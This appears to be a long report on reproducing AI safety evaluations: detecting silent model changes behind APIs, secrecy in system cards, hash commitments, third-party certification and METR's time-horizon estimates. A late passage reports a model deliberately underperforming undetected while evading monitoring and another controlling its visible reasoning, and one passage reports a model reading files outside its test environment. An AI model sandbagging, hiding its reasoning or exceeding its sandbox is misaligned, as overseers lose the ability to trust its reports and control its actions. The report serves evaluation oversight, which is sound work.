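For example, suppose two reference continuations agree at 10 positions on average, two API continuations at 12, and a reference continuation and an API continuation at 8. The distance is 10 + 12 − 2 × 8 = 6. If the API served the same model in the same way, all three averages would be about equal and the distance would be close to zero. The random divisions show how far from zero it can get by chance.

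With the false-alarm rate set at 5%, the test had a median power (the share of real changes it detects) of 77.4% against compressed models and models that put a hidden watermark in their text. It was much weaker at detecting a change from 32-bit to 16-bit weights. It detected every complete replacement of one model by another, except when one Llama model replaced another, where it detected about three in four.

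Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial endpoints, each a single model as served by one company, in the summer of 2024. They used a stricter false-alarm rate of 1% and compared each endpoint with both 32-bit and 16-bit weights. The test flagged 11 endpoints, when chance alone would be expected to flag fewer than one. Some differences were large. One company's version of Llama 3 8B was about as far from Meta's weights as GPT-3.5 Turbo was. Each audit cost less than a dollar.

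Cai and colleagues later got less encouraging results from the same test. When they ran it on models compressed to 8 bits, its statistical power stayed below 20% for the smaller models. For the larger ones, it did no better than chance when only 20% of the answers came from the compressed version. A routing fault like Anthropic's also affects only some requests, so this kind of test could easily miss it.

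Detection is even harder because hosts choose different default temperatures, penalties for repeated words and system prompts, often without documenting them. A test that treats all these differences as model changes will wrongly flag honest hosts. *API-TAIL* (2026), from TokenRhythm Technologies, recalibrated a version of Gao and colleagues' test to tolerate such differences. With 200 requests, the recalibrated test detected none of the cases in which a host sent 10% of requests to another model.

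*API-TAIL* proposes a different method for these partial substitutions. An auditor runs the claimed model on their own hardware and calculates how surprising each API reply would be if that model had written it. The auditor then finds the single temperature that best fits the batch, which removes most of the effect of unusual settings. The auditor counts the replies that are still more than three standard deviations more surprising than expected from the model, and compares that count with those from 16 to 19 honest configurations.

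The false-alarm rate was at most 6.9% on any of 26 ordinary endpoints. When 10% of replies came from another model, 200 requests were enough to detect it at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. The other three settings all involved the previous release of the same model at the same size. In one of them, the method never detected the other model, even with 400 requests. The hardest case to detect may therefore be a host sending some traffic to an old version of a model, which could plausibly happen by accident during an upgrade.

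The choice of prompts can determine whether compression is detectable. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) tested a small Qwen model against a version compressed from 16 to 4 bits. Suppose a share ε of requests goes to the compressed version and a share q of its replies show signs of compression. The chance that m requests show no sign is about e^(−εqm). With prompts that allowed many different answers, q was 0.42, so if a tenth of requests went to the compressed version, about 72 requests would give a 95% chance of seeing at least one sign. With prompts that left little room for variation, q was 0.06, barely above the false-alarm rate of about 5%.

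### Monitoring models whose weights are secret

Most leading models have secret weights, so an auditor can't run a trusted copy. One of two substitutes is to use the provider's own API as a reference when checking a reseller. *KBF* (2026) describes an audit of this kind that caught all 155 economically important substitutions in its tests and raised no false alarms in 16 comparisons of an endpoint with itself. Such an audit helps when an evaluator has reached a model through an intermediary, but it can't show whether the official API has changed over time.

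To check whether the model has changed, the evaluator needs samples from the day of the original run. Gao and colleagues' design requires only 25 × 10 × 50 = 12,500 tokens of output, which costs very little, so an evaluator could save such a set with every published score. Including some of the evaluation's own prompts is sensible, because a filter that blocks questions about weapons will not change continuations of Wikipedia passages.

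Regular monitoring can also show when a change happened. Some APIs return the probabilities of the most likely next tokens as well as the text. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues sent the single letter "x" to 189 endpoints every hour for more than four months and tracked these probabilities for the first token of the reply. They found 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. If changes came at random at that rate, about a third of endpoints would change within six months. The team had no independent record of what the providers had done. When it asked four providers about earlier suspected changes, two did not answer and two said they could not share details.

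The team monitored 19 endpoints at OpenAI, including a dated GPT-4o snapshot, and found no suspected changes there. It flagged a change to GPT-4o on Microsoft's Azure. These results are modest evidence that snapshots stay fixed when the company that makes them also hosts them, and a reason to record the host.

Only 23% of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a large gateway to many providers, returned probabilities. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues therefore developed a version that needs only text. It searches for prompts on which two possible first words are almost equally likely, because even a small change to the model tends to make one clearly more likely. They monitored 53 low-cost endpoints for 23 days and saw lasting changes in eight. The method works best at temperature zero, so it is less suited to APIs that no longer accept that setting.

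These tests show that something has changed, but not what changed or whether it matters for safety. A new server program might alter the first word of many responses without affecting refusals, or a new filter might alter only refusals. A detected change is therefore a reason to repeat the evaluation.

### What each remedy preserves

Complete stored outputs preserve the evidence behind a score. By 17 August 2026, about ten weeks after Sarkar's measurements, the commercial service had withdrawn four of the eight models in the ranking. Sarkar had kept 293 raw outputs and could still use them for a new analysis, which would have been impossible with only the summary scores. A comparison of the stored lists with the rules marked in the prompts showed that almost one in five items that a model listed as copied was not marked there.

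Sarkar concludes that the study can no longer be run as specified. That is true of the hosted versions, but the models were open, so someone who still has the weights could run them on their own hardware. That would test the same weights in a different serving setup. If a provider has withdrawn a closed model everywhere, outsiders have only the stored outputs.

An open-weight model can serve as a fixed control. The evaluator runs it through the same harness as the closed model and publishes both scores. A reviewer can later rerun the control to check whether the harness still gives the same result. The evaluator should keep a copy of the weights and run them on their own hardware with a recorded version of the serving program, since 34 of the 37 changes that Chauvin and colleagues suspected were in hosted open-weight models. The control should also score somewhere in the middle, because a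 model that refuses every request would keep refusing through many changes to the harness.

A dated snapshot keeps particular weights available until the provider retires it, but the provider can still change the filters in front of the model, and individual servers can still malfunction.

Providers can also promise to keep a model's weights after retiring it. Anthropic committed to this in November 2025, and its current page repeats the commitment to preserve them long term. Anthropic acknowledges there that researchers lose access to retired models, and says it hopes to make past models publicly available again but gives no date. Preservation therefore keeps a future re-run possible but doesn't let a reviewer do one now. Anthropic could close much of this gap without reopening old models to everyone, for example by running a retired model for a few days a year for reviewers who want to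 check a published safety result. Reviewers would also need the old serving software and safeguards, because the weights alone would not recreate the system that produced a published refusal rate.

Special hardware could prove which model answered. A trusted execution environment is a sealed part of a processor that can sign a statement about the code and data it has loaded. A provider could use one to show, without revealing the model's weights, that they have the same hash in autumn as in spring. In a test by Cai and colleagues with a small Llama model, using one reduced throughput by less than 3% when the server handled 64 requests at once, and by about 15% when it handled one. The provider has to agree to set it up, and the proof doesn't help anyone re-run a model that the provider has since switched off.

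### A refusal rate that fell by ten points

Suppose an evaluator sends 500 harmful requests to a closed model in spring and reports that it refused 82%. In autumn a reviewer repeats the test under the same model name and gets 72%. A ten-point gap on the same 500 requests is far too large to be chance variation between runs. The evaluator saved every reply and ran an open-weight control model, which refused 64%.

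The reviewer starts by applying the autumn scorer to the spring replies and rerunning the control through the whole autumn harness. The table shows three possible outcomes.

| Spring replies, autumn scorer | Control model, autumn harness | Most likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| 73% | 55% | The scorer has changed |
| 82% | 55% | The prompts or settings have changed |
| 82% | 64% | The tested model, its serving or its safeguards have changed |

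In the first case, the replies are the same as in spring, but the scorer counts fewer of them as refusals. The author may have edited the scorer's code, or the judge model may have been called by an alias that now points to another model. The control falls by the same amount because it goes through the same scorer. The reviewer should then read the replies whose verdicts changed to decide which version of the scorer was right, since the published 82% could be the wrong figure.

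In the second case, the scorer reproduces its earlier verdicts, so the fault must come earlier in the harness. Perhaps an update dropped a system prompt with instructions for both models to follow a safety policy. Comparing a spring prompt with an autumn prompt in the logs should reveal such a change.

The third outcome points to the provider, but two faults in the harness remain possible. The control runs on the evaluator's own server, so it does not test the code that calls the provider's API. If the spring version of the harness still runs, the reviewer can use it to call the current model. A result near 72% would rule out the newer code as the cause.

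The scorer may also work better on the old model's replies than on the new model's. For example, if it is a keyword grader and the current model declines by offering general safety advice, it would score the spring replies and the control correctly but miss many of the autumn refusals. The reviewer can check this by having people grade a random sample of replies from both dates without telling them which date each reply came from.

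The drop can also have more than one cause. If re-scoring the spring replies with the autumn scorer gives 79%, the scorer accounts for about three of the ten points. If the control falls from 64% to 61%, and re-scoring its spring replies also gives 61%, the prompts have probably not changed. That leaves about seven points to attribute to a change by the provider.

The reviewer can look up the model name in the provider's changelog and deprecation schedule. If the spring run used an alias and the old snapshot is still available, the reviewer can rerun the evaluation on that snapshot. A score of 82% would mean that the alias now points to a different snapshot. If the old snapshot also gives 72%, the reviewer can compare new samples of ordinary text with those stored in spring. A clear difference would suggest a change in serving or in the weights. If only refusals differ, a change to the safeguards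 is more likely, though a small change to the model could look similar. The reviewer may have to ask the provider which it was.

The reviewer's report should give both rates with their dates. In the third case, the spring score was right for the system that existed then, so calling the gap a failed replication would be unfair to the original author. The lower rate is the one that matters to current users. It may also mean that the model has become less safe since its developer published the original result. A reviewer who dismissed the gap as an API problem would miss that possibility.

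### Sciences that can't repeat an observation

Full transcripts of an evaluation preserve details that the original scorer ignored but a later reviewer may need, even when the model can no longer be run. Physicists have similarly relied on detailed records of an exploding star in a neighbouring galaxy, from which underground detectors caught about two dozen neutrinos in 1987. Nobody can repeat that observation, but the teams kept records of the individual detections, and physicists have used them to test new theories ever since. They could not have done so with only the first papers' estimates of the star's energy.

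The comparison with the explosion fails because a provider chooses when to withdraw a model and could let people run it again. Withdrawing a model still does harm, even if its transcripts are well archived.

Stored replies also cover only the prompts that somebody sent. This is a serious limit in safety work, where claims are often about what an attacker could get from a model. If researchers discover a new jailbreak after a model is withdrawn, they can't use old transcripts to test whether the model was vulnerable to it. Someone has to run the model again.

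## When prompts, tasks or code are withheld

Outsiders often can't repeat a safety evaluation, even while the model is still available, because the developer keeps the prompts, the test items or part of the code private. Developers have good reasons for some of this secrecy, but it lets the company making a safety claim decide how much of the evidence anyone else can check.

### Reasons for secrecy

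Published test items get into training data. A model that has memorised the answers to 30% of a test and can work out 40% of the rest scores 58% instead of 40%. OpenAI therefore advises evaluators to prefer private or newly written tasks. Even new questions can leak. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports a score of 91% on mathematics problems taken from research papers posted in June 2026. (A system card is the report a developer publishes with a new model, and the two names refer to one model with different safeguards.) Anthropic acknowledges that the training data may include some of those papers.

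Test items that leak into training data do more harm in some safety tests than in ordinary benchmarks. If a developer trains a model on the 500 harmful requests in a public refusal test, the model may learn to refuse those requests and little else, and it will look safer than it is. Inflated scores for dangerous capabilities are less worrying because they make a model look more dangerous than it is.

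Some test material would also help people do harm if published. One biology test in Anthropic's card measures whether a model can design DNA fragments that get past the screening used by DNA-synthesis companies. Publishing those tasks with worked solutions would come close to publishing instructions for evading the screening. Publishing a jailbreak that still works raises the same problem.

Other material is commercially valuable or private. CoBench, one of Anthropic's internal tests, gives the model a past snapshot of the company's codebase, logs and internal messages, and asks it to diagnose problems that engineers had solved. Releasing the tasks would show competitors and attackers how the company works. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tests based on difficult examples from real use of the company's products, including a set about teenagers that covers self-harm and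 eating disorders. If those examples contain users' own words, OpenAI has a duty to keep them private.

### What secrecy costs

A developer that reports its own results has an interest in good ones. It can mislead readers without falsifying anything, by releasing the prompts, tasks and code only for the evaluations that went well and describing the others in a sentence. Readers may have no way to tell that it selected them this way.

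Secrecy also hides honest mistakes. OpenAI published its GPT-6 Astra card on 3 September 2026 and revised the scores for HealthBench, a medical benchmark, on 22 September because it had misconfigured the original runs. Outsiders could have noticed that the scores were wrong only because HealthBench is public.

Outsiders could get around a private harness by building their own, but only if they can test the same model. Anthropic ran its main tests of hacking ability on Mythos 5.1 with the safeguards off, and only vetted users can access that model directly. The public gets Fable 5.1, which on most interfaces passes flagged requests to an older model. DeepLearning.AI's *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* describes how a similar arrangement affected outside tests of the earlier Fable 5. The evaluation company Vals AI reported 93.2% on the science test GPQA Diamond when the older model answered the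 blocked questions and 55.6% when they counted as failures, so neither figure shows how well the unfiltered model would have done.

*Increasing Trust in Research with Third-Party Reproducibility Certification* describes a case from medicine that shows the risk of basing important claims on private evidence. In May 2020 *The Lancet* published a study of chloroquine and deaths from COVID-19. When independent reviewers tried to check it, Surgisphere, the company that held the data, refused to hand over the full dataset. The journal retracted the study two weeks after publication.

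The reasons for secrecy remain valid despite these objections, but each one applies to only part of a harness. For example, the risk of leaks justifies hiding an answer key, but not the number of crashed runs.

| Part | Reason to withhold it | What the developer can still publish |
|---|---|---|
| Test items and answers | Leaks, privacy and, on dangerous subjects, misuse | The number and kinds of items, and a random sample where safe |
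| Attack prompts | Misuse, while the attack still works | The type of attack and the number of attempts |
| Agent scaffold | Commercial value | The tools, memory and budget, plus a score with a public scaffold |
| Scorer and judge's instructions | Leaks, if they contain answers | The code and general rules, without the answers |
| Settings, failed runs and averaging rule | Hardly any | All of it |
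| Transcripts | Misuse and privacy | The verdict on each item |

Publishing a scorer carries some risk, because a developer could train a model to satisfy it. But keeping the scorer private does not prevent this when the developer wrote it.

### What two system cards disclose

Anthropic's card describes some evaluations in much more detail than others. The table compares its descriptions of Terminal-Bench 4.0, a later version of the coding benchmark, and the automated behavioural audit. In the audit, one AI model puts the tested model in awkward situations and another grades how it behaves.

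| Part of the harness | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Behavioural audit |
|---|---|---|
| Test items | 66 tasks from an outside benchmark | About 2,100 scenarios, which Anthropic describes by type but does not print |
| Scaffold | Claude Code in its "bare" mode | An investigator model that can play the user, simulate tools and restart conversations |
| Scorer | The benchmark's own tests | Claude Mythos 5, with a short definition of each measure |
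| Amount of data | 10 or 15 attempts per task | About 4,100 investigations per model |
| Uncertainty | Standard errors of 1.6 to 2 points | 95% confidence intervals |
| Outside comparison | A public leaderboard | None on the same scenarios |

An outsider can check Anthropic's Terminal-Bench score of 52.3% for Claude Opus 5 against the public leaderboard, which lists 51.8%. The audit bears more directly on safety, but a reader can't repeat it or see how the judge applied a measure such as "cooperation with human misuse". Fear of leaks is a fair reason to withhold the scenarios, but a weaker reason to withhold the judge's full instructions.

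The details Anthropic does give help readers find weaknesses. On ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking tasks, the model under test also judged whether its own successful attacks had used the intended flaw, so readers can discount the result somewhat. An appendix also lists the websites that Anthropic blocked during a test with web search, so other evaluators can block the same ones.

As an unusual check on its own account, Anthropic also gave Claude Mythos 5 access to many of its internal Slack channels and asked whether a near-final draft of the card's alignment section was misleading. The model judged the draft accurate but listed some omissions. Two were observations that Anthropic had grouped internally with an incident in which the new model read files outside its test environment. Anthropic replied that outside partners would have to approve any description of them, and that it found both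 less concerning than the incident it had reported. The check had some value, because readers would not otherwise have known that these observations existed. But Anthropic trained the reviewer, wrote its instructions and controlled whether its opinion was published.

OpenAI's card says that attacker models wrote one set of jailbreak prompts by trying to break earlier GPT models. Half of the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used to generate training data. Using a separate attacker guards against the leak problem, but targeting earlier models biases the comparison with them. Suppose two equally robust models each refuse 90% of a large pool of attacks, and their failures are independent. If an evaluator keeps only the attacks that beat the first model, the first refuses none of them and the second still refuses 90%. OpenAI warns that the older models score lower because the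 prompts targeted them. Without the prompts, a reader can't tell how much of GPT-6 Astra's lead comes from this bias.

OpenAI also warns against comparing scores across cards, because its policies, graders and datasets change. Readers trying to judge whether its models are becoming safer therefore depend on which older models OpenAI chooses to include in each new card.

### Six levels of disclosure

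Developers can choose among several arrangements between full release and complete secrecy. The table lists them roughly in order of how much an outsider can check, most first.

| Arrangement | What an outsider can check | What they must take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Full release | The whole harness, and the score if the model is available | That the released files are the ones that ran, unless they can re-run them |
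| Public code and scorer, private tasks | How the harness prompts and scores | That the tasks and answers are sound |
| Public sample of tasks | The sampled tasks | That the rest are similar |
| Confidential inspection by a named reviewer | The reviewer's identity and published findings | The reviewer's judgement, and that the laboratory showed them everything relevant |
| Blind test by a third party | A score that the developer did not calculate | That the hidden test is sound and the model is the released one |
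| Published hash, later release | Nothing at first; later, whether the files have changed | Everything until the release, and afterwards that these files produced the score |

NVIDIA comes close to full release. According to Chlebus, in *The Science and Practice of Open and Scalable LLM Evaluations*, it has published its exact evaluation settings, including the prompts, sampling and scoring, with every model release since Nemotron 3 Nano. But full release makes a test less useful over time, as its items spread into training data.

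Anyone can run ARC Prize's standard harness on its public games, but ARC Prize keeps other games private for its own verified scores. The public games may not be representative. GPT-5.6 scored more than five points higher in OpenAI's run on the public games than in ARC Prize's list. The settings may have differed, or the public games may be easier.

Testing a model through an API also sends private tasks to the provider, which can keep them. Anthropic required all users of Fable 5 to let it retain their prompts and outputs for 30 days. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that ARC Prize refused to expose its private games on those terms and did not run its verified tests. ARC Prize has since listed a score for the later Fable 5.2, but a provider's terms can still block an independent test. METR also keeps some tasks private and faces the same risk of exposure when it tests models this way.

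METR's examination of Mythos 5.1 is an example of confidential inspection. Anthropic gave METR ten business days of API access with the model's reasoning visible, scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. METR concluded that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. It added that it had not set out to verify compliance with Anthropic's risk thresholds and had used one source that it could not disclose.

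This is much better evidence than Anthropic's word alone, since METR ran some tests itself. But METR relied mainly on information from Anthropic, and its published findings don't mention any check of the harnesses behind the 212 scores. An inspection can fail even when the reviewer reasons well, if nobody outside the company has verified the numbers.

#### NIST's blind tests

NIST launched AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), a programme of blind tests, in July 2026. Under its road map (NIST, 2026), data providers supply a dataset that others can't get and a task to perform on it. Model providers submit models, which NIST tests on the hidden data in a closed environment. NIST then publishes each model's scores with the name of the dataset, the task, the metric and a measure of uncertainty.

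The programme began with three tests and the results of one model, and NIST plans to expand it in four phases to hundreds of tasks, datasets and domains. None of the three tests is about safety. According to NIST's *FAQs*, they cover quantum dots (tiny semiconductor structures), genomics and events in video. NIST cautions that scores on so few tasks may not carry over to new ones.

The design could suit dangerous subjects, because NIST protects the data and models it receives as controlled unclassified information, a government category for sensitive material. A biosecurity group could contribute test items that it would never publish. If NIST runs the model in its own environment, the developer also cannot keep the questions.

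However, participation is voluntary, so a developer that expects a bad result can decline to take part. It could also submit a model with different safeguards from the one it sells. Faults are also harder to find when a test is hidden. OpenAI could find the broken tasks in SWE-Bench Pro because its reviewers could read them. If a blind test had as many faults, every model would get a misleading score from a neutral source, and few people would be able to tell. NIST could reduce this risk by having a second group of experts inspect each dataset in confidence.

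### How a hash commitment works

A laboratory that can't release its harness yet can still ensure that any later change to the files would be detected. Robert Hooke did something similar in 1676, when he published the letters "ceiiinosssttuv". Two years later he revealed that they were an anagram of *ut tensio, sic vis* ("as the extension, so the force"), his law of springs. The anagram kept the law secret while limiting what he could later claim to have known.

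A cryptographic hash does the same job for files of any size:

1. The laboratory puts the prompts, test items, scorer and settings into one archive file, and adds a long random string.
2. It applies a hash function such as SHA-256, which turns the archive into 64 characters.
3. Before the evaluation, it publishes those characters somewhere that records the date and that it can't edit.
4. It runs the evaluation and reports the score with the hash.
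5. Once secrecy is no longer necessary, perhaps because the developer has blocked the jailbreak, it releases the archive.
6. Anyone can apply the same function to the archive and compare the result with the published hash.

The random string stops people from guessing the contents. Suppose ten multiple-choice questions are public and only the answer key is secret. With four options each, there are 4¹⁰ possible keys, or about a million, and an ordinary computer could hash all of them in seconds. A SWHID of the key alone could be attacked the same way, because it is calculated without a random string.

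If the hashes match, the archive existed by the publication date and nobody has changed it since. The match does not prove that the harness was sound, since a scorer that accepts wrong answers can be hashed too. It also does not prove that the laboratory used those files. The laboratory could commit to one harness and run another, or publish hashes for 20 harnesses and later release only the most flattering one. Readers therefore need a complete list of the laboratory's commitments, with a release date for each, though the laboratory might still miss those dates.

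Fixing a bug after committing to a hash also breaks the match. The laboratory should then publish a new hash with an explanation and keep the old archive, so that a reviewer can later compare the two versions.

A commitment can make a public sample more trustworthy. Suppose a laboratory adds a random string to each of 1,000 test items, hashes each item separately and publishes the list of hashes. An outsider then picks 60 items at random for release. The laboratory can't choose its best items or repair the bad ones before release. If 5% of all the items are faulty, the sample will contain at least one faulty item about 96% of the time. Once released, the 60 items may end up in training data.

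### How economists check confidential data

Economists often use data that they can't publish, such as tax records or a company's transactions. The American Economic Association requires them to show that other people can access it. *Reproducibility and Transparency versus Privacy and Confidentiality* (Vilhuber, 2023) explains that confidential data is less of a worry than data that only one researcher or team can ever use.

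Vilhuber's staff usually test this by trying to get the data themselves. In 2021 they signed confidentiality or data-use agreements for 48 manuscripts. One covered eBay's transaction records. The authors helped arrange it, but the staff then had unrestricted and independent access. Another paper used Swedish prison records on a remote server that Vilhuber could access only from Europe, so the check had to wait for a trip there.

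Vilhuber compares the effect to the threat of competition in a market. Researchers have more reason to be careful when someone else could run the same code on the same data, even if nobody does. Vilhuber suggests that one independent and unbiased person with access might be enough. This hypothesis is encouraging for AI laboratories, which are far more likely to admit one reviewer than everyone.

When journal staff can't get access, a specialist agency may be able to. The French non-profit cascad has an arrangement with CASD, a secure centre that holds confidential records from French ministries and other public bodies. CASD's *Reproducibility Certification* describes the procedure. The author sends cascad the paper, the code and a list of the software used. A cascad employee, accredited by the French committee on statistical confidentiality, then gets temporary access to a virtual machine,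 separate from the author's, that contains the code and the confidential data.

According to Pérignon, in *The Role of Third-Party Verification in Research Reproducibility*, the reviewer recreates the author's software environment, runs all the code, compares every number in the tables and every curve in the figures, then reports each step and any discrepancy. If the review is for a journal, the report goes to the editor, who decides whether the paper passes. Afterwards, CASD and cascad seal and archive the data, code and documentation.

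CASD says certification takes 15 to 30 days. Cascad charges €500, and CASD pays for the secure environment for a project's first certification, then charges €2,000 for each later one. CASD reports more than 30 certifications since the pilot. Pérignon, who co-founded cascad, points out that 91 journals had published articles using CASD's data. With one accredited agency, each journal doesn't need to complete its own lengthy application.

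### Certification inside an AI laboratory

A similar arrangement could work for AI evaluations, at least for checking the calculations. The laboratory would load the stored outputs, the scorer and the aggregation code onto an isolated machine. A reviewer would re-score the outputs, try some control submissions, read a random selection of transcripts, and leave with a report but no test items. The reviewer would not need the tested model's weights, and a review of 15 to 30 days could finish before many releases if the laboratory submits the harness early.

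In the French system, CASD holds the data independently of the researcher, so cascad knows that it has the same records the researcher used. An AI laboratory is both the author and the keeper of the evidence, which is a serious difference because it could give the reviewer edited logs. If the laboratory publishes a hash of the complete logs on the day of the run (a hash commitment), the reviewer can at least confirm that nobody has altered them since. For the most important evaluations, the reviewer could also watch a small re-run.

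Independence depends on who chooses and pays the reviewer. A reviewer who needs the laboratory's next contract, or early access to its next model, has a reason to be lenient. Pérignon proposes that journals and research funders share the cost of compulsory checks. AI developers could likewise pay into a common fund that assigns reviewers for a fixed fee, and a laboratory could object to a reviewer only by stating a conflict of interest. Sharing reviewers might also save money. Pérignon cites an estimate that one verification team for 12 economics journals would cut the average cost of a check from $763 to $330.

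Publication rights matter just as much. When authors voluntarily request a CASD certificate, it goes to them, so they could keep quiet about a failed attempt. A developer with the same right could publish only its successes. It would be better to announce each inspection before it starts and publish the reviewer's conclusion whatever it is. The laboratory could remove dangerous or secret details, but the reviewer should be free to tell readers that something is missing and whether it affects the conclusion. METR's note about its undisclosed source is a small example of this.

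Reviewers should also choose which evaluations to check. If a system card contains 60 evaluations and five have serious errors, a reviewer who examines six at random has about a 42% chance of picking at least one of the five. That chance is a substantial deterrent, and checking six takes about a tenth of the work of checking all 60. The reviewer could also add any evaluation that the release decision depends on.

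Access to reasoning traces, which can reveal that a model recognised a test, is harder to settle. Developers worry that competitors could use published traces to train their own models, but a reviewer could still read them on site. The traces may also be becoming less informative. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra could deliberately underperform without detection when researchers pushed it to evade monitoring, and Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 controls what appears in its reasoning more reliably than most of its earlier models. Reviewers still need the traces, but clean ones are only weak evidence that nothing was wrong.

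Anthropic's behavioural audit would be a good first case. A reviewer could read the judge's instructions and a random sample of the 2,100 scenarios, grade a few hundred transcripts without seeing the judge's scores, and publish how often the grades matched those scores. Readers would then have an independent measure of how far to trust the judge, and the scenarios would stay private.

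## A published result examined: METR's time-horizon estimates

METR's best-known result is a series of estimates of how long a task each new AI model can complete. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) credits METR's graph of these estimates with helping to build support for slowing AI development. METR publishes its analysis code and the outcomes of individual runs but keeps most of its test tasks private, so outsiders can check some parts of the result thoroughly and other parts hardly at all.

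### The measure

A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which METR predicts it will succeed half the time, measured by the working time a skilled person needs. It is not how long the model can work alone. METR's page of current estimates, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, explains that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

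METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt the tasks against the clock. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so attempts of one hour and four hours give two hours. A model then attempts each task about six to eight times, and METR fits a curve to the results:

p = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here p is the predicted chance of success, t is the task's length, h is the time horizon and β is the slope, which sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Suppose a model has a horizon of four hours and a slope of 1. The curve predicts success on 80% of attempts at one-hour tasks, 50% at four-hour tasks and 20% at 16-hour tasks. METR also reports an 80% horizon, which in this case is one hour. With a slope of 0.5, the 50% horizon would still be four hours, but the 80% horizon would be 15 minutes.

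For each model, METR's program chooses the h and β that make the observed results most likely. METR's March 2026 note on its modelling assumptions explains that the program groups similar tasks into families and divides each task's weight by the square root of its family's size (METR, 2026). A family of 16 tasks therefore counts four times as much as a single unrelated task.

Oddly, solving more easy tasks can lower a model's estimated time horizon. If Claude Opus 4.6 had solved every task shorter than 15 minutes, its estimate would have fallen from 12 hours to 9. Occasional failures on easy tasks flatten the fitted curve, and for a strong model a flatter curve reaches 50% at a longer task length. No task in the suite takes more than 30 hours, so there are few results at the long end to correct this.

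The estimates for strong models are also very uncertain. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6. METR warns that its current tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. A January 2026 note (METR, 2026) didn't mention this limit, but in it one of the method's main authors wrote that many people overstate the method's precision. In the title of METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also say that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

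### What METR has released

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the method with 170 tasks, a version METR now calls Time Horizon 1.0. Version 1.1 followed in January 2026 with 228. A citation of the current estimates would need roughly these entries, again with capitals for values to look up:

- *Estimates:* METR. Time Horizon 1.1 (January 2026), as corrected on 3 March 2026. Accessed ACCESS-DATE.
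- *Analysis code and run data:* METR. GitHub repository METR/eval-analysis-public, swh:1:rev:ANALYSIS-HASH.
- *Public tasks:* METR. GitHub repository METR/public-tasks, swh:1:rev:TASKS-HASH.
- *Framework:* UK AI Security Institute. Inspect AI, version INSPECT-VERSION.
- *Agent scaffold:* SCAFFOLD-NAME and version. For most early models this was the GitHub repository poking-agents/modular-public.

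METR's page links to the code and data without naming a commit, so authors should record the commit they used. The last two entries are harder to complete. METR's announcement of version 1.1 doesn't give the version of Inspect. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* names modular-public as the usual scaffold for the models it covers, with modifications for OpenAI's o1 and o1-preview. METR now tries each new model on a small set of development tasks before choosing a scaffold. The scaffold may be a general one, such as ReAct or Triframe, or a commercial one, such as Codex. METR's page describes this procedure but doesn't list the scaffold used for each estimate.

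The run data is the most useful release. Nguyen and Fithian used it to rebuild METR's graph for 26 models. Each row of their table gives the model, the task, the run number, whether the run succeeded and how long the task takes a person. This let them test other curves without calling a model or seeing a task.

#### Tasks

Instructions and solutions are public for only 34 of the 228 tasks, because METR wants to keep the rest out of training data. The public tasks are 28 of the 157 in HCAST, a varied set of software tasks; all five in RE-Bench, which covers machine-learning research; and one of the 66 very short tasks.

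An outsider could run a model on these 34 public tasks, but the result would be a poor check on its horizon. When METR removed the public tasks, its estimate of Opus 4.6's horizon fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes, mostly because the model had done so well on RE-Bench. It succeeded every time at one RE-Bench task that Opus 4.5 had always failed. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR found no sign in simple checks that the model had memorised RE-Bench. The drop may only reflect how much a handful of tasks can affect the estimate. For most other models, removing the public tasks changed the 50% horizon by no more than 5 to 10%.

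#### Human times

According to Nguyen and Fithian, METR lacks usable timings for 29% of the tasks and uses an expert's estimate instead. The problem is worst for long tasks, which matter most for today's models. Of the 31 tasks that should take a person at least eight hours, METR has timed people on only five.

METR estimates that 80% of individual timings are within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates are within a factor of four. An error in one task's length makes little difference, but an error shared across tasks shifts every horizon. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis treating human times as uncertain, using code written almost entirely by AI. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people moved the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Accounting for people's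 failed attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47%.

The doubling time, which is how long the longest horizon takes to double, was much more stable, changing by less than 10% in every variation. This makes sense because an error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor does not change the growth rate. But if METR assigned its strongest people to the hardest tasks, it would underestimate the length of those tasks in particular, and the doubling time could change. ErnestScribbler could not test this and has asked METR for the data.

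### From Vivaria to Inspect

With version 1.1, METR changed its tasks and its software at the same time. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53. It also replaced Vivaria, the framework it had built in 2023, with Inspect. METR (2026) reports new estimates for 14 of the 33 models that had old ones. Some of the other models were no longer available, some would have needed a different scaffold, and some were too weak at release to affect the trend.

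Estimates for recent models rose and those for old models fell. GPT-5's estimate rose 55%, from 138 minutes to 214, and Opus 4.5's rose from 289 to 320. The estimate for the November 2023 version of GPT-4 fell 57%, from 8.5 minutes to 3.6. As a result, the estimated doubling time since 2023 shortened from 165 days to 131.

Most of the new estimates were within the old confidence intervals, but this is weak evidence that the two versions agree. Those intervals show how far an estimate might move with an entirely new set of tasks, and METR points out that the two suites share many tasks.

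To find out how much of the change came from the software, METR ran five models on the old tasks in both frameworks, and three of those models on the new tasks in both. The table gives the resulting horizons in minutes.

| Model | Old tasks, Vivaria | Old tasks, Inspect | New tasks, Vivaria | New tasks, Inspect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 | 6.0 | 6 | 5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 59 | 56 | 57 |
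| o3 | 94 | 78 | 116 | 119 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 122 | 164 | Not run | Not run |
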